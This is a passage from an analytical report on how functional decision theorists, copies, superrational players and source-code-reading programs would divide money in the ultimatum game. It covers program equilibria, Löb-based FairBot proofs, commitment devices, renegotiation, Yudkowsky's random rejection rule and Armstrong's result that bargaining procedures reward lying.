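The calculation changes if each copy knows its role from the start and cares only about the money it will get in that role. The proposer does best if both copies choose an offer of $1 and a threshold of $1, which brings it $9. The responder does best if both choose an offer of $9 and any threshold from $1 to $9, which also brings it $9. If each copy chooses the offer and threshold that are best for itself, assuming that the other will choose the same ones, that assumption is false. The proposer offers $1, and the responder accepts only if its threshold happens to be $1.

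These two players run the same code, but they are no longer copies in the relevant sense, because the code receives a different input and has a different goal in each role. This problem is easy to miss in the prisoner's dilemma, because the best outcome the twins can reach together is the same for both, even though they are selfish too. In the ultimatum game, two selfish copies who know their roles have opposed interests and know each other's reasoning well, so they are in much the same position as two FDT agents who aren't copies.

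The $5 calculation also requires each copy to value what it would have received in the other role. The policy version of FDT partly meets this requirement, since it tells an agent to consider inputs that it might have received but didn't. Those inputs include the other role if a coin assigned the roles. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies to an agent that was built to be a proposer and could never have been anything else.

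The same question comes up in writing on acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can reason about one another. The introduction to *Acausal trade*, a series of online posts, assumes that an agent has no responsibility towards a goal it merely could have had, but adds that dropping this assumption might radically change the trade. A later post drops it and imagines each goal as a disembodied soul that negotiates before any agents exist. The post calls this a Rawlsian veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. The fair coin puts two copies behind such a veil. Whether they belong there depends on their goals, and sharing an algorithm doesn't settle it.

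### Whose payoff does the shared algorithm maximise?

*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, another online post, argues for an equal split without appealing to risk aversion. Adam proposes a division of $100 and Becky responds. The author thinks each should act as if they had made the best possible commitments for both roles in advance. If both commit to offering $50 as Adam and refusing less as Becky, they always agree, and the author concludes that this maximises a player's payoff in both roles. If a player instead commits to offering one cent as Adam and refusing anything below $99.99 as Becky, the opponent has probably made much the same commitments, and then both get nothing.

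The argument rules out policies that fail against themselves, but it doesn't single out $50. A player who offers $20 and accepts $20 or more also reaches agreement with a copy. That player gets $80 as Adam and $20 as Becky, which again averages $50. In the comments, the author also defends the equal split as a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. This is a good reason for strangers with similar habits, but exact copies don't need it because they will make the same choice anyway.

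One commenter asks what utility function a single algorithm would have if it controlled both players. If that function ranks an 80:20 split in Becky's favour highest, the algorithm will choose that split. It wouldn't need to follow FDT, because a CDT algorithm with the same joint utility function would have Becky accept every offer and Adam make the one that scored best. The commenter adds that the problem remains if the two players reason about each other separately.

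This objection seems right to me only in one respect too weak: the choice of function settles everything, as a small calculation shows.

Let the joint utility function give weight *w* to the responder's share and 1 − *w* to the proposer's, with the square root as the value of each share. The offer that maximises it is

$$x = \frac{10w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$$

Equal weights lead to an offer of $5. If the responder's share counts twice as much as the proposer's, so that *w* is ⅔, the offer is $8, which is the commenter's 80:20 split. If the value of money is linear, any weight above one half leads to an offer of $9 and any weight below it to an offer of $1. Assuming a fair coin settles the commenter's question by giving the two roles equal weight. This is natural when chance actually assigned the roles, but otherwise it needs an argument.

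### Superrationality and unequal roles

The best-known form of the argument from shared reasoning comes from Hofstadter (1985), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* and related essays. Superrational players assume that other rational thinkers with the same problem will reach the same answer, so they choose the answer that is best if everyone gives it. In a passage quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, he describes this as faith that reasoning is universal and denies that it involves any mystical kind of causality.

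This works well when everyone has the same role, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and formal accounts have mostly covered such games. *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) and *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) both study superrational actions in symmetric games. A coin toss makes the ultimatum game symmetric, since both players then choose from the same set of pairs. But superrational players who care only about average winnings would face the same 45-way tie as the copies. Without the coin toss, it isn't clear what "the same answer" would mean, because one player makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it.

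*What should superrational players do in asymmetric games* reports difficulty connecting superrationality to any particular bargaining solution. The post uses a lopsided prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives Alice 2 and Bob 18, and mutual defection gives each of them 4. If Bob can pay Alice, any payment between 2 and 14 makes cooperation better than defection for both. Choosing the payment is again a problem of dividing a gain. The post suggests 8, because it leaves both with 10 and makes the game symmetric again.

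For other games the post recommends the coco-value (short for "cooperative/competitive"), which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed. It splits a game into a team game, in which each player receives half of the combined payoff, and an advantage game, in which each receives half of the difference between its own payoff and the other's. Each player gets the best result of the team game, plus or minus the value of the advantage game when both play it as well as they can.

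Applied to the ultimatum game, this method gives each player $5. In the team game, any accepted offer is worth $5 to each player. In the advantage game, an accepted offer of *x* is worth 5 − *x* to the proposer and a refusal is worth nothing, so the responder refuses everything below $5 and the proposer has no reason to offer more. The advantage game is therefore worth zero to both. The responder gets its bargaining power from the assumption that only the difference between the players counts in the advantage game, which means it loses nothing by refusing a low offer there. That assumption comes from the Kalais' method, not from superrationality. *Similarity as an Extension of Symmetry* (2021) also covers games with unequal roles by adding an assumption, a restriction on players' beliefs modelled on the symmetry principle of bargaining theory.

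### An opponent who is only probably a copy

Real opponents are seldom exact copies. Hofstadter once invited twenty friends to play a large prisoner's dilemma, which Arbital describes. Each cooperator would receive $3 from every other cooperator and nothing from defectors. Each defector would receive $5 from every cooperator and $1 from every other defector. Universal cooperation would have paid $57 each and universal defection $19, but 14 of the friends defected and 6 cooperated. (Arbital's text swaps these two totals, although it also reports that five of the first seven replies were defections and that the final result kept the same proportion.)

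Arbital estimates that each early respondent's choice was correlated with those of about two others, which is too few for cooperating to be worthwhile. Given the payoffs, a player gains by cooperating only if at least 7 of the other 19 will choose as it does, or at least 10 if all the rest will cooperate regardless.

The following calculation for the ultimatum game is similar, but it is original to this report. Suppose the opponent is a copy of the agent with probability *r* and otherwise a CDT player who cannot predict the agent. A fair coin assigns the roles, the utility of an amount of money is its square root, and offers can be any amount from $1 up. The CDT player offers $1 when it proposes and accepts anything when it responds.

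1. As proposer, the agent keeps 10 − *x* whichever opponent it has, provided that *x* is at least *t*.
2. As responder to a copy, it receives *x* on the same condition.
3. As responder to a CDT player, it receives $1 if its threshold is $1, and nothing if its threshold is higher.

Raising the threshold above $1 therefore costs the agent (1 − *r*)/2 in expected utility and gains it nothing. With the threshold at $1, its expected utility is

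$$EU(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{10 - x} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r\sqrt{x} + (1 - r)\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives √*x* = *r*√(10 − *x*), and hence

$$x = \frac{10r^2}{1 + r^2} \quad\text{for}\quad r \geq \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Below one third, the formula gives less than the minimum, so the agent offers $1.

| Probability *r* of a copy | Best offer | Utility lost by raising the threshold above $1 |
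|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | $2.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | $3.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | $4.48 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | $5.00 | none, up to a threshold of $5 |

Correlation therefore gives an agent a reason to offer more, but not to refuse an offer. An agent that offers more can expect a better offer when it responds to a copy. Refusing helps only if it changes what the proposer offers. A CDT player who can't predict the agent will offer $1 regardless, and the shared algorithm already sets the copy's offer through *x*. The commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* similarly argues that Becky should accept an offer from a "5%-Bot", which always offers 5%, even if she chooses her whole policy in advance.

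If money has linear value, even a small doubt that the opponent is a copy removes the reason to be generous. Each extra dollar offered costs the agent a dollar as proposer and returns only *r* dollars as responder. At *r* = 0.9, the agent averages $5.00 by offering $1 and $4.80 by offering $5. The doubt therefore breaks the 45-way tie that exists when agents are certain they face a copy. They choose the lowest offer and the lowest threshold, and the proposer keeps $9, as it does between two CDT players.

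### Homo moralis

A model from economics leads to the same formula by another route. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which preferences evolution would favour in a population whose members meet in pairs and can't observe each other's preferences. Their answer is a type of person with the utility function

$$u_\kappa(x, y) = (1 - \kappa)\,\pi(x, y) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x)$$

Here *x* is the person's own strategy, *y* is the other's, π is the payoff, and κ is the degree of morality. At κ = 0 the person is selfish, and at κ = 1 the person does whatever would be best if everyone did it, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative. Evolution favours a κ equal to the index of assortativity, which measures how much more likely people with a rare type of preference are to meet someone of that type than other people are. This index is one half for siblings.

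Replacing κ with *r* and *y* with the policy of a CDT player turns this into the expected utility in the previous calculation. But *r* is a belief about who the opponent is, whereas κ is part of what the person wants. Someone with κ = 1 acts as if the other player will do the same, even when the other player plainly won't.

Alger and Weibull handle the unequal roles by giving each person an equal chance of being the proposer, and they say that evolution then selects preferences behind a veil of ignorance. A strategy is again an offer and a threshold, and the two can differ, whereas some evolutionary models require them to be equal. The game usually has many equilibrium outcomes, and the equal split is always one of them. At κ = 1 it is the only one because of risk aversion, as with the copies.

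*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012), a longer version of the paper, contains the details. With square-root utility and $10 to divide, the lowest equilibrium offer under their condition is 10κ²/(1 + κ²), the same expression as above. Two siblings with κ = ½ would offer each other at least $2.

Higher offers are also possible in equilibrium if the threshold equals the offer. Thresholds matter here because the opponent may refuse, while the CDT player in the previous calculation accepted every offer. The longer version describes the highest equilibrium offer as increasing with κ, which conflicts with the published result that the equal split is the only equilibrium at κ = 1. Checking the possible deviations with square-root utility suggests that the highest offer instead falls from $10 at κ = 0 to about $9.52 at κ = ½ and $5 at κ = 1.

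So two moderately moral people could settle on almost any division, depending on which thresholds are already common. One person can't get better offers by privately raising their threshold. Alger and Weibull (2012), in slides for a talk on *Homo moralis*, point out that a responder benefits from being known to dislike inequality, but preferences that nobody can observe have no value as a commitment.

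## Why is there no agreed split between two different functional decision theorists?

Nobody has worked out how an FDT proposer and an FDT responder would divide the $10 when they are not copies of each other. Yudkowsky gives a definite split for every other pairing, but he acknowledged in 2016 that he knew of no formal solution for this one in any plausible system. His only suggestion, an informal one, is that responders refuse unfair offers at random. Research on programs that read each other's code explains much of the difficulty, but it leaves all nine divisions possible.

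### Both sides can argue for $9

FDT is often summarized as "do what you would have precommitted to do". If the responder could have bound itself before the proposer chose an offer, it would have bound itself to refuse anything below $9, leaving the proposer to choose between $1 and nothing. By this rule, the responder should refuse anything below $9. But the proposer could equally have bound itself to offer every responder $1, leaving the responder to choose between $1 and nothing. By the same rule, the proposer should offer $1. If both follow the rule, the responder refuses the offer and both get nothing.

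Yudkowsky calls this situation precommitment warfare and sees no way for either side to commit "logically first". He imagines two agents that can rewrite their own code. If a proposer offers $9 to any responder that has rewritten itself to accept only $9, every responder has a reason to rewrite itself that way. The proposer therefore has a reason not to give in, even though giving in would earn it $1, and a responder has the same kind of reason to refuse an offer of $1.

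The difficulty also appears in the formula for choosing policies. To compare thresholds, the responder has to know what the proposer would offer if the responder's algorithm returned each one. This is easy with a CDT proposer, which makes its best reply to the threshold. But an FDT proposer is also working out its own policy, partly from what it expects the responder's algorithm to return. The formula gives a threshold of $9 if the responder assumes that the proposer's policy depends on the responder's, and an offer of $1 if the proposer assumes that the responder's policy depends on the proposer's. If each policy depends on the other, the model contains a loop, and the formula doesn't specify how to evaluate it. Copies avoid the loop because a single output of their shared algorithm sets both policies.

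### A game of hard and soft policies

A two-by-two game, original to this report, illustrates the conflict. Each player chooses either a hard or a soft policy.

- A hard proposer offers everyone $1. A soft proposer offers $9 to a responder who would refuse anything less, and $5 to any other responder.
- A hard responder refuses everything below $9. A soft responder accepts any offer.

The table gives the proposer's payoff first.

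| | Hard responder | Soft responder |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard proposer** | $0, $0 | $9, $1 |
| **Soft proposer** | $1, $9 | $5, $5 |

This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best choice depends on the opponent, because a player does better being soft against a hard opponent and hard against a soft one. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomness, and the hard player gets $9 in each. The equal split is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain $4 by switching to its hard policy.

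There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Let *h* be the probability that the opponent is hard. A hard policy then earns 9(1 − *h*) on average, and a soft policy earns 5(1 − *h*) + *h*. A player is willing to randomise only if the two are equal:

$$9(1 - h) = 5(1 - h) + h, \quad\text{so}\quad h = 0.8$$

Each player bargains hard with probability 0.8, and bargaining fails when both do, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Each player's expected payoff is $9 × 0.2 = $1.80, so together they lose an average of $6.40 of the $10.

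If a hard player insists on *d* dollars and leaves the other 10 − *d*, the same calculation gives *h* = (*d* − 5)/5, so smaller demands waste less money.

| What a hard player insists on | Probability of being hard | Bargaining fails | Each player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 0.2 | 4% | $4.80 |
| $7 | 0.4 | 16% | $4.20 |
| $8 | 0.6 | 36% | $3.20 |
| $9 | 0.8 | 64% | $1.80 |

A forum post, *The Ultimatum Game*, describes nearly the same game with $100 to divide. A Hardliner proposes or accepts only $99 for itself, and a Compromiser will accept as little as $1. The post calls this game easy compared with the prisoner's dilemma, because three of the four combinations divide the full $100 and the wasteful one, two Hardliners, is not an equilibrium. That is true if players don't randomise, but each player prefers a different equilibrium. With the post's figures, in the equilibrium where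 both players randomise, each is a Hardliner with probability 0.98, they fail to agree 96% of the time, and each expects $1.98.

The 0.8 also matters for an FDT agent that doesn't toss a coin, because its best policy changes at that point. If it thinks its opponent is hard with a probability below 0.8, it does better by being hard. Suppose two agents each think the other is hard with probability one half. Each expects $4.50 from its hard policy and $3 from its soft one, so both are hard and both get nothing. Both applied the decision theory correctly, but their expectations about each other were incompatible.

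### Why the excluded divisions come back

Subgame perfection rules out all but one of the game's 511 equilibria because the others require refusals that a CDT responder would not carry out. An FDT responder would carry them out if they were part of its chosen policy, so this reason for ruling out the other equilibria no longer applies, and every division from $9 and $1 to $1 and $9 is possible.

The same is true of the proposer. An ordinary proposer meets any threshold, because keeping $1 is better than keeping nothing. An FDT proposer may have a policy of offering $4 to a responder whose threshold is at most $4, and $1 to anyone more demanding. Against that policy, a responder does best with a threshold of $4 or less. If the responder's threshold is exactly $4, neither player can gain by changing its policy, and each would carry out its refusal if the other demanded more. The same holds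 for any other amount from $1 to $9.

FDT thus solves the problem of credibility, but credibility was the basis for singling out one division, so an argument for a particular split between FDT agents needs another premise.

### Programs that compare their texts

Economists and computer scientists have studied a closely related problem, in which players delegate their decisions to programs that can read each other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's text, and their outputs determine what the players do. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. The players who write the programs are ordinary payoff maximisers, so this models mutual transparency rather than FDT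 itself.

Tennenholtz first proves that cooperation is possible in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other player's program has identical text and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most the payoff of mutual defection, so neither player gains by switching programs.

His second theorem, which economists call a folk theorem, covers games in general. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that the players can produce by randomising independently and that give each player at least its threat point. He assumes that the players use an agreed programming language, that every program halts, and that the programs can compare their texts.

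Tennenholtz does not discuss the ultimatum game, and the applications to it in the rest of this section are original to this report. The responder can hold the proposer to $0 by refusing every offer, and the proposer can hold the responder to $1 by offering the minimum. All nine divisions give each player at least these amounts, so each is a program equilibrium. Some wasteful outcomes also qualify, such as the proposer offering $5 and the responder accepting one time in five, which gives each player $1 on average.

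For example, both players might submit this program:

1. If the other program's text is identical to this one, offer $7 as proposer and accept $7 as responder.
2. Otherwise, offer $1 as proposer and refuse everything as responder.

A proposer who submits a different program gets nothing instead of $3, and a responder who does so gets at most $1 instead of $7. But the same program with $3 in place of $7 is just as stable. If one player submits the $7 version and the other submits the $3 version, the texts differ, so each program punishes the other and both players get nothing. The punishment that makes each division stable therefore also prevents a deal between players who chose different divisions.

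### Conditional commitments and the choice of contract

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) extends the result to commitment devices of every kind, including lawyers, contracts and newspaper advertisements. It first warns that commitments that depend on what the other side does can be impossible to keep together, or can allow more than one outcome. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices keeps both promises. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each commit to matching the other's move, they could both cooperate or both defect. The hard and soft policies have the second problem. If each player commits to doing the opposite of what the other does, the commitments don't determine which player is hard and which is soft.

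Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the opponent's device instead of the opponent's move, so every pair of devices has exactly one outcome. They prove that any finite two-player game has a single collection of devices whose equilibria cover every payoff pair that the players could reach with a joint lottery and that gives each player at least its threat point. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can also play the original game without one.

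In their proof, each player names a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback. If the two plans are the same, the devices add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to run a lottery that neither player can bias. If the plans differ, both players use their fallbacks, which hold the opponent to its threat point. In some games, the joint lottery widens the range of possible outcomes. In one example, Tennenholtz's equilibria give two equally treated players at most 3⅛ each, and the lottery gives them 5 each. The lottery does not widen the range in the ultimatum game, because the responder can already accept each offer with whatever probability it likes.

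The theorem therefore requires both players to name the same plan, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this takes considerable coordination. They compare it to an estate agent's office with a possibly infinite stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two choosing the same contract without talking, but think it fairly likely if they can talk first, even though nothing they say is binding. That is plausible for people who mainly want the sale, but talking helps less when both players intend to hold out for $9, because each can use the conversation to insist on it.

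Kalai and colleagues also discuss a game in which two players want the same indivisible item, such as custody of a child. A player gets it only by insisting while the other yields. Under their contract, each player seals a 1 or a 2 in an envelope, and one player gets the item if the numbers match while the other gets it if they don't. A player who picks at random then has an even chance, whatever the opponent writes. In the ultimatum game, a similar contract could give even odds to the $9 to $1 split and its reverse, so each player would get $5 on average. But the players would first have to agree on even odds, and a proposer who thinks it deserves $7 will want odds of three to one in its favor. Kalai and colleagues suggest that someone might design a collection of devices that allows only "fair" outcomes, but the designer would have to decide what is fair.

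### Proofs in place of matching texts

Text comparison is fragile even in the prisoner's dilemma, since two programs that differ by one character will defect against each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues use proofs to remove this weakness in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014). Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but LaVictoire and colleagues prove that it cooperates.

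The proof relies on a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", then it can also prove *S* itself. The same method works for a bargain over a chosen amount *q*. The proposer's program offers *q* if it can prove that the responder accepts *q*, and otherwise offers $1. The responder's program accepts *q* or more if it can prove that the proposer offers *q*, and otherwise refuses everything. *A* stands for "the proposer offers *q*", *B* for "the responder accepts *q*", and □ for "it is provable that".

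1. The proposer's code guarantees that □*B* → *A*, and the responder's code guarantees that □*A* → *B*.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains a proof of each part, so □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *A* ∧ *B*. Both programs find the proofs they need, and the responder gets *q*.

This argument works for every *q* from $1 to $9, so it gives no reason to prefer one amount over another. If the proposer's program uses $3 and the responder's uses $7, they reach no agreement, because the proposer can only offer $3 or $1 and the responder never accepts less than $7. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programmers can independently choose "cooperate", because mutual cooperation is the obvious improvement on mutual defection for both players. In the ultimatum game, they have to choose an amount, and they disagree about which one.

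Even the prisoner's dilemma contains a bargaining problem if the players' programs can randomise, rather than only cooperate or defect outright. With the payoffs from Arbital's repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates with probability two-thirds. The first would average $1.33 and the second $2.33. Both get more than the $1 they can secure by defecting, so by Tennenholtz's theorem this is an equilibrium too.

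FairBot needs a sound formal system, enough computing time to find the proofs, and a reliable exchange of source code. Its opponent doesn't have to be written in the same programming language or use exactly the same formal system. LaVictoire and colleagues also present PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. They consider this more rational. A similar proposer in the ultimatum game would offer $1 to a responder who accepts everything. They don't conclude that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Their answer is "no, not yet", because the set-up is too artificial.

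### Attempts to narrow the range

Letting players read each other's programs does not by itself rule out any of the ultimatum game's 511 equilibria. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomise survives as a program equilibrium, because the players can submit programs that ignore their opponent and always do the same thing.

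Duclaux and colleagues also test which equilibria selection would favour, using a model in which programs that earn more become more common. Programs cooperated more the more they knew about their opponents. But these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they give little guidance on divisions that the players rank in opposite orders. The theory is still young even for this simpler game. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes the outcomes of single games between such programs as "counterintuitive and poorly understood", and the outcome for one pairing of simple programs was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues settled it.

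Programs can also simulate each other instead of proving things about each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that avoid an endless regress by sometimes acting without running a simulation. If the programs share a source of random numbers, their equilibria include every achievable payoff pair that gives each player strictly more than its threat point. In the ultimatum game, that covers every division in which the responder gets at least $2. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot produce all of Tennenholtz's equilibria. This narrows the range in some games, but only because it limits what the programs can enforce, which gives the players no reason to prefer one division.

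*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gets closer to the problem of two FDT agents because it allows players to be wrong about each other. Each player submits the program that is best according to its own beliefs. In the paper's example, two people's AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time, and each person prefers a different slot. If each player expects the other's program to give way to one that always insists, both submit programs that always insist, and the meeting never happens.

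One proposed remedy is a program that can renegotiate. Each player's program first works out the outcome of both players' default policies. If that outcome is wasteful, each program specifies a set of better outcomes that it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs carry out one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

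DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well if it renegotiates far enough to guarantee both players a minimum payoff. This minimum is the lowest payoff a player gets in any outcome that wastes nothing. A player can safely add the outcomes needed for this guarantee to those it accepts, because they don't raise the opponent above its minimum, or above what it would have received anyway, so the opponent has no new reason to hold out. The most important assumption is that players are certain nobody will punish a program for renegotiating or for adding these outcomes. Programs must also be able to recognise each other as renegotiators, and players must prefer to accept more outcomes when doing so makes no difference to their expected payoff.

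In the ultimatum game, the guaranteed minimum is $1 for each player, since the proposer gets $1 in one efficient division and the responder gets $1 in another. Two hard players would therefore get $1 each on average instead of nothing. All nine divisions give both players at least $1, so the guarantee excludes none of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't be raised in general, because players may have beliefs under which they never get more than the minimum.

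The guarantee can even make hard policies more attractive, because being hard no longer carries any risk. A player facing a hard opponent now gets $1 by being either hard or soft. A player facing a soft opponent still gets $9 by being hard and $5 by being soft. If both players respond by being hard, each gets $1, less than the $1.80 they would average by randomising without the guarantee. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares a player's programs under fixed beliefs about the opponent and does not compare bargaining with and without renegotiation.

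## Can random rejection make a fair offer the proposer's best choice?

Suppose that an FDT responder regards $5 as its fair share but isn't sure that the proposer agrees, and the proposer offers $4. (The next section discusses where the $5 figure could come from.) Yudkowsky first rules out two simple policies for responding.

The responder could refuse every offer below $5. A proposer who predicts this will offer $5. But both players lose money if the proposer honestly has a slightly different idea of fairness. For example, if offers could include cents, a proposer who thought $4.99 was fair would offer that, and both would get nothing.

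The responder could instead accept every offer, as a CDT responder does. That wastes nothing, but it invites offers of $1.

Yudkowsky suggests a compromise, the random rejection rule. The responder accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it.

### Deriving the rule

Let *a*(*q*) be the probability that the responder accepts an offer of *q*. A proposer who offers *q* keeps 10 − *q* if the responder accepts, so it averages (10 − *q*) · *a*(*q*). It could have had a certain $5 by offering $5. The lower offer is therefore worse for the proposer if

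$$(10 - q)\cdot a(q) < 5, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad a(q) < \frac{5}{10 - q}$$

The responder earns *q* · *a*(*q*) on average from such an offer, so it accepts as often as this limit allows, with a probability slightly under 5/(10 − *q*). If the fair share is *f* dollars instead of $5, the limit is (10 − *f*)/(10 − *q*).

At exactly the limit, the proposer would average $5 whatever it offered, and would have no reason to choose the fair offer. Yudkowsky gets the small extra margin by raising the fraction to a power just above 1:

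$$p = \left(\frac{5}{10 - q}\right)^{1.01}$$

Multiplying this by 10 − *q* gives the proposer's average gain:

$$(10 - q)\left(\frac{5}{10 - q}\right)^{1.01} = 5\left(\frac{5}{10 - q}\right)^{0.01}$$

For any offer below $5, the fraction in brackets is less than 1, and it shrinks as the offer falls. The proposer's gain therefore falls too, but only by about a cent for each dollar cut from the offer, because raising the fraction to the power 0.01 brings it very close to 1.

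| Offer | Probability of acceptance | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

(Yudkowsky gives $4.98 and $3.32 for the $4 offer because he rounds the probability to 83% first.)

Random rejection can therefore make a fair offer the proposer's best choice, provided that the proposer knows the responder's rejection probabilities and wants only money. But when the proposer offers $1, the proposer gets three cents less on average than with a fair offer, while the responder gets $4.45 less. Yudkowsky doesn't mind this imbalance, because the rule is meant to remove the proposer's reason for making low offers, not to make the two players' gains equal.

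The rule also works only if the responder chooses a whole policy. When the random draw comes out as "refuse", a CDT responder offered $4 would ignore the draw and take the money.

### Other ways to reject at random

Many other acceptance probabilities also make $5 the proposer's best offer. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a 2024 post that recommends Yudkowsky's rule, suggests accepting a fraction of the money with a probability equal to that fraction. The proposer then averages $2.40 from offering $4 and $2.50 from offering $5, so it does best by offering half. But the responder accepts only 40% of $4 offers and rejects half of all fair offers. The post's author replies that Yudkowsky's rule accepts as often as a responder can without becoming exploitable.

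A greedier schedule can hurt the responder who adopts it. In a discussion under *Probabilistic Negotiation*, another post about the rule, someone asks why a responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of its share. With whole-dollar offers, this schedule raises the proposer's best offer to $7, but the responder accepts that offer only 49% of the time and averages $3.43.

A more basic objection in the same discussion is that random rejection can't get a better offer from a calculating proposer than flatly refusing everything below $5 would, and that it may encourage an optimistic proposer to make a low offer. Both points are correct. Random rejection does better than flat refusal only when the proposer makes a low offer anyway, for example because it sincerely thinks $4 is fair. With that offer, the responder averages $3.33 instead of nothing.

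*Probabilistic Negotiation* also describes a real attempt at something similar. The author, who worked in financial risk analysis, told his boss how likely he was to stay after each possible performance rating: 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for one below average, and 50% for being put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. His boss did not see the roll. The author had offered a way to make it verifiable, but the company didn't think that was necessary. If an opponent suspects that a player would secretly roll again, it has no reason to believe the player's stated probabilities.

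### The proposer's version

A proposer can also face an unfair demand. Suppose it thinks $5 each is fair and meets a responder who refuses anything below $6. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends offering $6 with a probability slightly under 5/6, and otherwise offering less and letting the responder refuse. The responder then averages slightly less than $5, so its demand gains it nothing. For a demand of *d* dollars, the probability is slightly under 5/*d*.

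If the responder refuses anything below $9, the limit is 5/9, and Yudkowsky accordingly says that the proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. He also mentions two stricter possibilities. The proposer could simply offer $5, or it could offer $9 half of the time and $1 otherwise, which would give the responder an average of $4.50. (Opponents who have bound themselves to a demand raise further questions, which belong with commitment.)

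These probabilities are for a responder that refuses every offer below its demand. A responder that follows the random rejection rule with a fair share of $6 would accept an offer of $5 about four times in five, averaging about $4 from such offers. If the proposer offers this responder $6 five times in six and $5 the rest of the time, the responder averages 6 × 5/6 + 4 × 1/6 = $5.67 and profits from its higher claim. To prevent this, a proposer whose other offer is $5 has to offer $6 less than half of the time.

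### What Armstrong proved

Random rejection wastes money whenever the responder refuses. Yudkowsky accepted this waste because the mathematician Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining method can both avoid all waste and remove every incentive to lie.

The proof uses the concept of Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Every accepted division of the $10 is Pareto-optimal, but a refusal is not.

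In *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, Armstrong considers procedures that choose an option, or a lottery between options, based on how much two players say they value each option. He assumes that the outcome is Pareto-optimal according to the stated values, and that it treats the players symmetrically if the stated problem does. He proves that under any such procedure, a player gains by lying in some situation.

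His proof compares two bargaining problems that look identical after one player has lied. In each pair below, the first number is the option's value to player X and the second is its value to player Y.

| Option | First problem, true values | Stated values after either lie | Second problem, true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
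| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| E | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

1. In the first problem, honest players get option B, the only Pareto-optimal outcome that treats them equally.
2. Now Y claims that B is worth only 0.4 to it, which produces the middle column. The Pareto-optimal outcomes there are B itself, lotteries between A and B, and lotteries between B and C, along with A and C. A and every lottery between A and B are really worth more than 0.95 to Y, so Y would profit from those. If Y's lie is not to pay, the procedure must choose B, C or a lottery between them.
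3. In the second problem, honest players get option E, worth 0.55 to each.
4. Now X exaggerates how much it values B and D, which produces the same middle column. The procedure can't tell the two cases apart, so it must again choose B, C or a lottery between them. All of these are really worth at least 0.6 to X, which is more than the 0.55 it would have got honestly.

So either Y can gain by lying in the first problem or X can gain by lying in the second. The proof needs only one such case and does not show how common they are. A commenter calls the result a special case of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, an older result in economics about trade between people with private information.

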